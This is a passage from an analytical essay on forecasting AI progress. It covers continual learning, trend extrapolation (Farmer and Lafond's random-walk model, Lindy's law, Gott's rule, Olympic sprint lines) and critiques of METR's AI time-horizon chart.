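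Alexander has a stronger argument that a new method, once discovered, could catch up quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and most of that time went into building bigger models. The data centres now exist, so a company could quickly give a new method as much computing power as the old one has. He therefore expects a new paradigm to start where language models stop and to continue at about the same rate. This happened in the numerical example when the fourth method arrived on time. Jets also kept aircraft speed rising after 1945, but no new method did so after 1976. AI currently differs in that several rich companies badly want the next method.

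### Continual learning as a test case

Continual learning, the ability to learn lastingly from experience after training, as an employee does on the job, is a supposed barrier specific enough to test these arguments. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why it is hard for language models. A model stores all its knowledge in the same set of weights, so training it on something new tends to overwrite earlier knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Companies therefore freeze the weights before release. To compensate, they let the model read its earlier notes, search a database or take in very long texts, much like a man with no long-term memory who writes everything down.

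In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and a major bottleneck that nobody would remove within a few years. He explained his reasons more fully that December in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that AI companies were paying to train models to use a browser or build a spreadsheet, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn such skills at work. Most jobs also require countless small skills specific to one workplace. His example was a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a certain type of cell. Engineers could easily train a model to do that, but they would have to do it again for the next laboratory and the next task.

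Patel thinks human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years and will arrive gradually. He also expects AGI within a decade or two, so he agrees with the optimists that the barrier will fall but disagrees about when.

Some people at Anthropic were optimistic about solving continual learning. Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Others thought that the problem might not matter. The researcher Nathan Lambert expected that ever larger systems with more context would become indistinguishable from human learners without any new method.

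Patel also rejects the idea that AI will solve the problem by automating AI research. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could find an algorithm that has eluded people for most of a century. A reader replied below his essay that the system would not need that ability. If it could write all the code and help analyse experiments, the reader argued, it would speed up ordinary research, and 5 to 15 years of work might take one to three. The reader's argument is stronger, because a tool can help people create an ability that it lacks. Electron beams, for example, could not mass-produce chips but helped to make the machines that did. However, the reader's figures for the speed-up are guesses.

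By late 2026 researchers had built several tests of how well AI agents (models that work through a task by themselves) learn from experience. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Learning Bench* that agents often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned. Agents with special memory systems did worse than agents that kept their earlier work in the model's context.

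*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, contains 120 simulated jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the company's coding tool, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the jobs. Letting agents revise failed work after feedback raised the typical score by only 5.3 percentage points. These figures reflect both learning and the ability an agent starts with, since an agent that cannot do the first assignment has no chance to show what it would have learned from it.

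Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, with half an hour for most problems. One copy of each agent kept its files and history from problem to problem, while another started afresh each time. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five experienced copies were still ahead. Experience helped the agents find good solutions sooner but seldom helped them find better ones. However, Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once, and a series of at most five short problems provides far less experience than a year in a job.

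All the agents in the October and November tests had frozen weights, so the results measure how well notes and long contexts substitute for lasting learning. These substitutes work to some extent, and language models have taken over much of software engineering despite relying on them. But the substitutes fall well short of what Patel described.

Methods that do change the weights exist as prototypes. Google's Nested Learning gives a network some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly, to protect old knowledge, but its demonstration model had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model has. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the method was not a breakthrough and probably only made the model forget a little less. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a small model write its own training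 notes and update its weights from them. According to *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Mint, the model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving more than 70%.

In early December 2026, Douglas's prediction had less than four weeks left, and no company had publicly fulfilled it. Mint reported in October that the weights of released models still did not change with use. Its columnist suspects that AI companies could already sell models that keep learning but are holding back mainly for safety, because a model that changes after release may no longer behave as it did when the company tested it. Liu thinks the basic technical problems remain unsolved. If the columnist is right, continual learning resembles supersonic travel, which engineers could provide but companies chose not to offer. The small scale of the published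 prototypes fits Liu's view better, though companies may have gone further in private.

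## How far past trends predict future levels

Nobody can say when AI's next method will arrive, so most forecasts rely on the pace of progress so far. Karl Popper gave a general warning about relying on trends in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws of its own. Unlike a law of nature, which holds without exception, a trend describes one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that confusing the two, and seeing trends such as technical progress, had led people to believe in historical laws.

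One of Popper's examples came from Marx, who observed that societies accumulate more and more machines and factories. In a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, Popper accepted this trend but doubted that it would persist in a fast-shrinking population. He thought that anyone who relies on a trend should keep trying to imagine conditions under which it would disappear. He wrote that his opponents could not do this and accused them of "a poverty of imagination".

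Popper explained that astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Human societies are neither isolated nor repetitive. He also argued that nobody can establish a law by watching a single unique process. Someone who had studied only one developing caterpillar, however carefully, could not predict that it would become a butterfly.

Popper's argument is good against laws of history, since there is only one human history, although critics such as Hudelson reply that he never showed such laws to be impossible. It is weaker against technological forecasting, because there are many technologies and forecasters can learn from earlier ones, just as someone who has watched fifty caterpillars knows what to expect of the next. A forecast can also be useful without being certain. It can give a probability, and forecasters can check how well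 such probabilities match what happens.

### Forecasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond ran this check on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polyester and Japanese beer. For each one, they went back to a past year and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, using only the six years of data up to then. They repeated this year by year, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

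Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

y next year = y this year + μ + noise

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the noise is a random shock with a typical size σ. On this scale, solar modules averaged −0.10 a year, which is a fall of about 10%. Transistors averaged −0.50, a fall of 39%, and American milk averaged −0.02, a fall of about 2%.

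The more familiar method is to draw a straight line through the logarithms, which treats a bad year as a temporary departure from the line. In a random walk, a bad year sets the technology back permanently, because the next year's progress starts from wherever this year's ended. The shocks therefore add up, and forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m past yearly changes to estimate the drift, the average squared error is

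σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) explain in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the first term, τ, comes from future shocks and the second, τ²/m, from misjudging the drift. The estimated drift is typically wrong by σ/√m a year, and after τ years the error is τ times as large. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the past record (τ = m). In longer forecasts, misjudging the drift contributes more error than future shocks do.

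The real errors grew with the forecast period much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones, so the shocks cancel out less. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the spread of the errors matched their model. They also found that using longer records, up to 16 years, made the forecasts more accurate. This is evidence that rates of progress are fairly steady, because older data would have been misleading if the rates changed often. For forecasts of more than 11 years, costs fell slightly more slowly than the model predicted, though few of the series are long enough to test this.

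The 53 technologies are a biased sample. Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost data they could find, which excluded technologies that never reached the market and so had no price. They also dropped 13 of their original 66 series, about one in five, because costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and American corn. The results therefore apply to technologies that improve, and do not show how likely a technology is to improve.

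Farmer and Lafond also made this cut with hindsight, because they judged each series as a whole, including years that their imaginary forecaster could not have seen. A technology that improved for a while and then got worse would tend to drop out, which makes trends look more dependable than they were. They got similar results on random halves of the sample, but both halves have the same selection bias. The sample is also narrow. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 series, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, a year before an oil crisis made many of the raw materials far more expensive.

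The omissions probably matter less for the size of the errors, since a random walk can also describe a cost that trends upwards or has no trend. The study shows that a forecaster who knows a technology has been improving can estimate roughly how wrong a forecast of its cost is likely to be.

### The chance of passing a barrier by a date

The same formula can turn a trend into a probability. Suppose that a level has to rise tenfold to pass a barrier. Over 20 years of records, it has risen by an average of 0.2 a year in natural-log units, or about 22%, with yearly noise of 0.2. The chance that it will be above the barrier in 15 years works out as follows:

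- The gap is ln 10, or 2.30.
- The expected rise is 15 × 0.2 = 3.00, which is 0.70 more than the gap.
- The error variance is 0.2² × (15 + 15²/20) = 1.05, so the standard deviation is about 1.02.
- The barrier is therefore about 0.68 standard deviations below the expected level, and 75% of a bell curve lies above that point.

The table gives the chances for other distances and dates.

| Years ahead | Tenfold rise | Hundredfold rise | Thousandfold rise |
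|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 15 | 75% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 30 | 98% | 79% | 30% |
| 60 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If the level followed its trend exactly, it would pass the tenfold barrier after 11.5 years. With the noise, it has a 35% chance of being above the barrier after 10 years and a 25% chance of being below it after 15. The best-so-far record is slightly more likely to have passed the barrier than the table shows, because a level can cross and then slip back.

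The 75% figure falls to about 67% with five years of data instead of 20, and to about 69% with 20 years of data if shocks persist as strongly as Farmer and Lafond found.

The bottom row is much less trustworthy than the others. The model has a constant drift and no ceiling, so nearly every barrier falls in a long enough forecast. Farmer and Lafond's main tests stopped at 20 years, and a level could fit the model for that long while still approaching a ceiling. The 95% chance of a thousandfold rise therefore comes mostly from the model's assumptions.

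When people say that a technology will never be cheaper than its rival, the barrier is the rival's price, which can also change. To forecast the gap between the two costs, a forecaster subtracts one drift from the other and, if the costs vary independently, adds the two error variances. Farmer and Lafond compared solar modules with a hypothetical competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose price had no trend. They forecast that solar would have an even chance of being cheaper by about 2024.

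### Lindy's law and Gott's rule

All these figures assume that the trend continues. In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids, Scott Alexander discussed how long to expect it to last. He was answering people who argue that AI's rise may soon flatten because every exponential eventually does. He thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For anyone who considers AI a complete mystery, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb he also applied to the wait for a new paradigm.

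Alexander dates the present trend, in which developers improve AI by building bigger models, from 2019. The trend is seven years old, so it has a 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, chance of ending within two years. That estimate is a reasonable reply to someone who expects the trend to flatten right away.

But the answer depends on when the trend began. The chance is 11% if it began with modern deep learning in about 2010, and 50% if it began with the step-by-step reasoning models of 2024.

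Alexander's formula is the same as one the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that nothing was special about the moment of his visit. On that assumption, there was a 75% chance that at least a quarter of the Wall's life had passed, which meant it would last at most another 24 years. It fell 20 years later.

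Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argued that Gott's reasoning holds only for someone who does not know a thing's age. If Gott picks things at random, half will be in the first half of their lives. But once he learns the age of one, his prediction should depend on how long things of that kind usually last. In 1999 Caves collected the birth dates of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Six were over ten years old, and he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age, so at the two-to-one odds Caves offered, Gott could have expected to win $3,000. He declined. When Caves checked in 2008, all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

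Caves considers the rule the best available when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, which is close to Alexander's own condition. AI doesn't really meet that condition, because companies plan data centres years ahead and analysts can estimate how long the companies can keep building them. Alexander reports that forecasters who study such inputs expect developers to be able to keep scaling at the current rate for another few years.

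Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) gives a better justification for the rule. Suppose that a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows whether that chance is large or close to zero. Trends with a large chance tend to end early, so each year that a trend survives is evidence that its chance is small. If every value of the yearly chance up to some maximum was equally likely at the start, the probability of surviving to age t becomes almost exactly proportional to 1/t. The trend then has an even chance of reaching twice its present age, which is Lindy's law.

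The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace solved a similar problem two centuries ago. Suppose an urn contains an unknown mixture of black and white balls, and each ball is put back after it is drawn. If the first n balls drawn are all white, the chance that the next one is black is 1/(n + 2). By the same formula, a trend that has held for seven years has an 11% chance of ending in the next year and a 20% chance of ending within two years, close to Alexander's 22%.

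As a trend gets older, observers may therefore only be learning that it was robust from the start, rather than seeing it get stronger. Ord also shows that the effect disappears if the yearly chance of ending rises exponentially with age, as the risk of death does for people in later life, and that it fades if that chance is certain to be above some minimum. Either exception could apply to a trend that depends on spending several times as much money every year.

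Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven is the median, not the mean. The chance of lasting at least x more years is 7/(7 + x), which is 50% for 7 years, 25% for 21, 10% for 63 and 1% for 693. These chances shrink so slowly that the mean is infinite. Even if no trend could last more than another 1,000 years, the mean would be about 35. In another version of the law, the mean equals the present age, but Ord shows that this requires a different distribution. The median would then be only 2.9 more years, and the chance of ending within two years would be 40%.

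Lindy's law gives little support to the claim that every barrier will fall. If a barrier is x years away at the present pace, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/(7 + x) chance of reaching it. If the level doubles every year, a barrier 128 times as high as today's level is seven years away, and the trend has an even chance of reaching it. For a barrier 2 million times as high, the chance is 25%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the barrier gets higher. Alexander says that anyone who thinks AI will never reach some level has the burden of explaining why. Lindy's law, which he recommends, is a good explanation if the level is far enough away, unless another trend takes over from this one.

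To combine Lindy's law with the random walk, suppose that the 20-year-old trend in the earlier example may end at any time, with the chances the law gives, and that the level then stays where it is. The chance of a tenfold rise within 15 years drops from 75% to about 50%. The effect is greater for more distant barriers. A thousandfold rise would take 35 years even if the trend were exact, and a 20-year-old trend has only a 37% chance of lasting that long. These figures may be too pessimistic, because the errors Farmer and Lafond measured already include the effects of some trends that broke.

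### Misses in both directions

Forecasters who expect a trend to flatten can be wrong year after year. Alexander's examples include the solar power scenarios in the *World Energy Outlook*, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes annually. Edition after edition showed yearly additions of solar power levelling off, but they kept growing. United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates also repeatedly showed the decline slowing, but the rates kept falling at the same pace.

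The IEA says its scenarios are not forecasts but descriptions of what would happen under stated assumptions, such as the policies governments have already adopted. This is a fair defence of the agency, though not of anyone who used the scenarios as predictions. Alexander chose these cases because the flattening had not occurred, so they cannot show how often it fails to occur.

In another comparison, extrapolating the trend gave a poor forecast. Farmer and Lafond cited an IEA scenario with high use of renewable energy, in which solar panels would generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. A simple extrapolation of solar energy's growth suggested that it could supply 20% of all the energy people consume by 2027. In 2024 solar panels generated about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people consume. The extrapolation will therefore prove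 far too high, but solar power will probably reach the IEA's 16% long before 2050. Farmer and Lafond had tested their forecasting method on costs, not production, and said they hoped to develop a similar one for production.

Straight-line extrapolations can fail even more badly. In *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004) fitted separate straight lines to a century of men's and women's winning times in the Olympic 100 metres. Women had been improving faster than men, and the extended lines crossed just before the 2156 Games, for which they predicted winning times of 8.079 seconds for women and 8.098 for men. The 95% interval for the crossing ran from 2064 to 2788. They also tried more complicated curves, but none fitted significantly better.

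Rice (2004), in *Sprint research runs into a credibility gap*, pointed out that the same analysis predicts a finishing time of less than zero seconds in about 2636. *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, on the Calling Bullshit website, extended the lines back to the first ancient Olympics in 776 BC, where the winner would have taken about 40 seconds, the pace of a brisk walk. The article suggests that the original paper may have been a joke about careless extrapolation.

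The straight trend lines for the Olympic 100 meters predicted winning times of 9.73 seconds for men and 10.57 for women in 2008, and the actual times of 9.69 and 10.78 were both within the margins of error. For 2024 the lines predicted about 9.55 and 10.30, but the winners in Paris ran 9.79 and 10.72. The lines summarized the past century well and gave a usable forecast for the next Games, but they were already inaccurate after 20 years.

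A logarithmic scale would have prevented the negative times, since an exponential decline never reaches zero, but the distant forecasts would still have been unrealistic. If winning times fell by 0.1% a year, somebody would eventually run 100 metres in under a second. Ruling out times that are positive but physically impossible requires knowledge of muscles and bones.

### When extrapolation earns trust

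An extrapolation is more trustworthy when it is short compared with the record it is based on. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, with seven years of data, future shocks and uncertainty about the rate of progress contribute equally to the error variance of a forecast seven years ahead. For a forecast twenty years ahead, uncertainty about the rate contributes nearly three times as much as the shocks.

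The measure also has to mean the same thing throughout. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in any year, so its cost is relatively easy to follow, but television sets have improved so much that their prices alone understate the progress. Even with electricity, some of the money went on making power stations cleaner and safer, and the cost per kilowatt-hour does not reflect those improvements. A trend can predict whether a barrier will fall only if the barrier is on the same measure. Cheaper computing, for example, does not by itself show what programmers will be able to make computers do.

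A forecast based on a past trend is easier to judge if forecasters have tried the same method on similar cases and counted how often it failed. They should choose those cases before they know the results, or at least by a rule that does not depend on the results. Otherwise they may include only trends that lasted, or only those that did not.

Popper's advice to look for the conditions behind a trend can also be applied to falling costs. According to a common theory, producers gain experience as they make more, so their costs fall by a fixed percentage each time their total output doubles. Lafond and colleagues tested this "experience curve" on 51 products and technologies and found that it forecast costs about as well as a simple time trend. For most of them, total output had grown exponentially, so it doubled at regular intervals and the two methods gave nearly the same forecasts.

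Forecasts based on time and forecasts based on total output differ if the growth of production changes. Suppose that total output has doubled every three years and that each doubling has cut the cost by 20%. If yearly production then stops growing, the next doubling takes about five years, the one after that about ten, and the one after that nearly twenty. The cost then falls more and more slowly, whereas a time trend would predict that it keeps falling at the same rate. It is seldom possible to tell from past data which method is right for a given technology. Lafond and colleagues mention research in which technologies improved a good deal with little accumulated production experience.

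Forecasters can sometimes find a limit by breaking a cost into its parts. Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity. If the price of coal stays as flat as it has been and plants burn it no more efficiently, the electricity can never become more than 60% cheaper, even if the plants cost nothing. A typical plant turns about a third of the coal's energy into electricity, so even doubling that to two thirds would only halve the fuel cost. The cost of building coal plants fell for decades until about 1980, and a forecaster who only extended that trend would have missed the limit set by fuel.

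## What the AI time-horizon trend shows

Many AI forecasts extrapolate from a single chart of the length of tasks that the best models can complete. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, first published it in March 2025. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express describes AI companies competing for the highest place on the chart and investors studying it for signs that the boom is fading.

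Ordinary test scores cannot show such a long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master each new test, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores are not comparable. METR grades every task by how long it takes a person, so ten-second and ten-hour tasks fit on the same scale, which has no maximum.

### How METR measures a time horizon

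A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
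2. The model attempts each task six times, and a computer scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. METR plots it against the model's release date on a logarithmic scale and draws a straight line through the leading models.

The curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

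where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the probability is one half.

METR first estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80% success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points give a β of about 0.58. The model's odds of success therefore fall by a third each time the task length doubles, and it has about a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task.

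The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model works. Models usually complete the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier problems.

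In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth, and better than hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at a finite date.

### From an hour to a working week

A forecast that extended the seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, would have been too low. The table compares it with METR's later estimates.

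| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Forecast from seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 1 hour (start) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 3.1 hours |
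| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 3.8 hours |

For every model after the first, even the low end of the interval is above the forecast. This is good evidence that progress sped up, but it is weaker than four independent confirmations would be, because the forecast starts from one uncertain estimate and all the models attempted the same tasks. An unrepresentative set of tasks could raise all their horizons together.

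The choice of tasks affects the trend. In early 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2019 stayed at seven months, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raised the estimated growth rate from about 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold, although the models were mostly the same. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

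The intervals are widest for the newest models because METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point and has too few that these models fail. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could put only a very loose upper limit on its ability. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. METR now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable on these tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview mainly shows that the tasks were too easy to measure its horizon reliably.

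*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds harder tasks, including more open-ended ones and ones that METR estimates would take people far longer. In *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America summarises an MIT Technology Review report that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, gives a horizon of about one working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to only about eight hours by then.

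In 2025, METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. A month of work is about two doublings beyond a week. If the recent pace holds, models will reach month-long tasks in mid-2027, well before the five years are up.

### An S-curve through the same points

Faster growth does not rule out a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had said that such a curve would not begin to flatten until far in the future.

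An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Around that point, METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. Doubling these figures puts the curve's ceiling at roughly four hours.

The early inflection point depends on how Ge and colleagues measured the curve's errors. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises the squared error in its logarithm. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 1 minute when the measured value is 5, and gives GPT-5.1 Codex Max 200 minutes when the measured value is 173. The errors are 4 and 27 minutes, so the second counts about 46 times as much as the first once they are squared. The error in the logarithm depends on the ratio between the curve and the measurement. GPT-4 is off by a factor of 5 and Codex Max by a factor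 of only 1.16, so on METR's measure the GPT-4 error counts about 120 times as much as the Codex Max error.

A fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons rose in a nearly straight line. The earliest models had horizons of seconds, so the curve could be wrong about them by a factor of a hundred and the error in minutes would barely increase. Measured this way, the S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because METR did not choose its line to minimise that error and their own models have more parameters.

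Fitting the logarithm of the horizon suits these data better than fitting the horizon in minutes, because the uncertainty grows with the horizon. METR can estimate an early model's horizon to within a few minutes, but its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 61 hours wide. A fit in minutes gives the most weight to the longest horizons, which have the widest intervals in minutes.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. In their model, a system's horizon is the basic language model's ability multiplied by a boost from training it to reason step by step. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They estimated that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the reasoning boost would do so in June 2026. Growth would then level off without another breakthrough of similar size.

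They proved a theorem about a simpler version, which multiplies k identical S-curves with inflection points spaced evenly in time. Long before its inflection point, each curve grows like e^x, where x is time, so the product of three such curves grows like e^(3x). Once the first curve flattens, the product grows like e^(2x), and once the second flattens, it grows like e^x. After the last inflection point, the product is always at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can grow no more than fourfold. Over a short stretch before that point, the growth looks roughly exponential.

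Over a longer period, the theorem's curve gets less steep on a logarithmic chart each time a factor flattens, whereas METR's trend has become steeper. This is evidence against the simple version but not against the two-factor model, in which the arrival of the boost from reasoning could speed up growth. Ge and colleagues say that the forecast depends on whether another such breakthrough is coming, and that judging this requires knowledge of the field.

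The S-curve and two-factor projections were both too low. Later models quickly passed the S-curve's plateau. When the paper appeared on 9 February 2026, METR had already published estimates of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about six for GPT-5.2. Even the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, five hours, is above the plateau. The two-factor model stayed close to METR's original exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattened. By July that seven-month trend had reached only about five hours, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16.

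These results refute a ceiling of four hours, but not the paper's main argument. Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. METR rejects S-curves partly because small changes in the data move the fitted ceiling enormously when only the early part of the curve is visible. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but also to doubt that the data can rule out one at a hundred or a thousand hours.

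### Equal multiples that are not equal steps

On METR's chart, the distance from 3 minutes to 30 minutes equals the distance from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests whether these increases are also equal steps in difficulty for AI. It uses the successes and failures of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for the models, then compares this difficulty with the time people needed.

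Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. An AI model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute tasks, but going from 30 minutes to 300 is a much bigger achievement. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models, which allowed for this flat stretch, predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method did on all 12 measures they used. The improvement was greatest for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period.

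They do not dispute that the time horizon has grown exponentially. They estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The flat stretch covers only a small part of the range, so it has little effect on the overall trend.

It matters more for forecasts. The tasks in this set go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should follow the same pattern. If a month-long project is hardly more difficult for a model than a week-long one, a small improvement could move the horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the horizon could stall while the models keep improving at their usual rate. Either could happen without a change in the pace of research.

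### Half right, on tidy tasks

Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR's tasks represent real work and that the time humans take is a meaningful measure. Other critics dispute both assumptions. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, published in May 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care METR had put into its tasks and technical report but called the premise flawed. He objected to measuring difficulty by the time humans take and to rating a model by tasks it gets right only half the time.

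On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well, apart from the flat stretch. But Nguyen and Fithian cite research in which human time predicted difficulty poorly, including METR's work on video understanding and another group's study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Marcus's doubt therefore has more support outside software.

When a model succeeds 50% of the time, much of the variation is between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks belong in which group can rely on the model more than they could if every task had a 50% chance of success.

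A 50% success rate is far too low for work where mistakes have serious consequences. If the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 held for very short tasks, the model's horizon would be about 7 minutes at 90% reliability and 7 seconds at 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the horizon at high reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

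If METR is right, the tasks AI can do at higher reliability are shorter, but their length doubles at the same rate. Going from 7-second tasks to hour-long ones at 99% reliability would take about nine doublings, which is three years if each doubling takes four months and more than five years if each takes seven. Someone can therefore accept the whole trend and still doubt that AI will soon do hour-long tasks that reliably.

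Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), argues that the results show almost nothing of substance, because the tasks are contrived and the people METR timed are a small, biased sample. He draws on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task, which leaves less room for judgment. The model does not have to cooperate or compete with other agents. Resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences.

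METR accepts much of this. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It also says that its timings probably overestimate how long an expert would take in an ordinary job, because the people it pays to do the tasks are like new employees who don't yet know the project.

These concessions affect the level of the horizons more than the trend. If METR's times were always three times too long, every horizon would be three times too high, but the doubling time would be the same. Witkin's conclusion is therefore too strong. His criticism would weaken the evidence for the trend if the bias changed with task length, which is hard to rule out because so few of the long tasks have measured times. METR also averages only the successful attempts, so if slower workers tend to give up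 on long tasks, the recorded times will be too short and the newest models' horizons will look lower than they are.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the trend with data AI companies had published about their own research. He found that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI.

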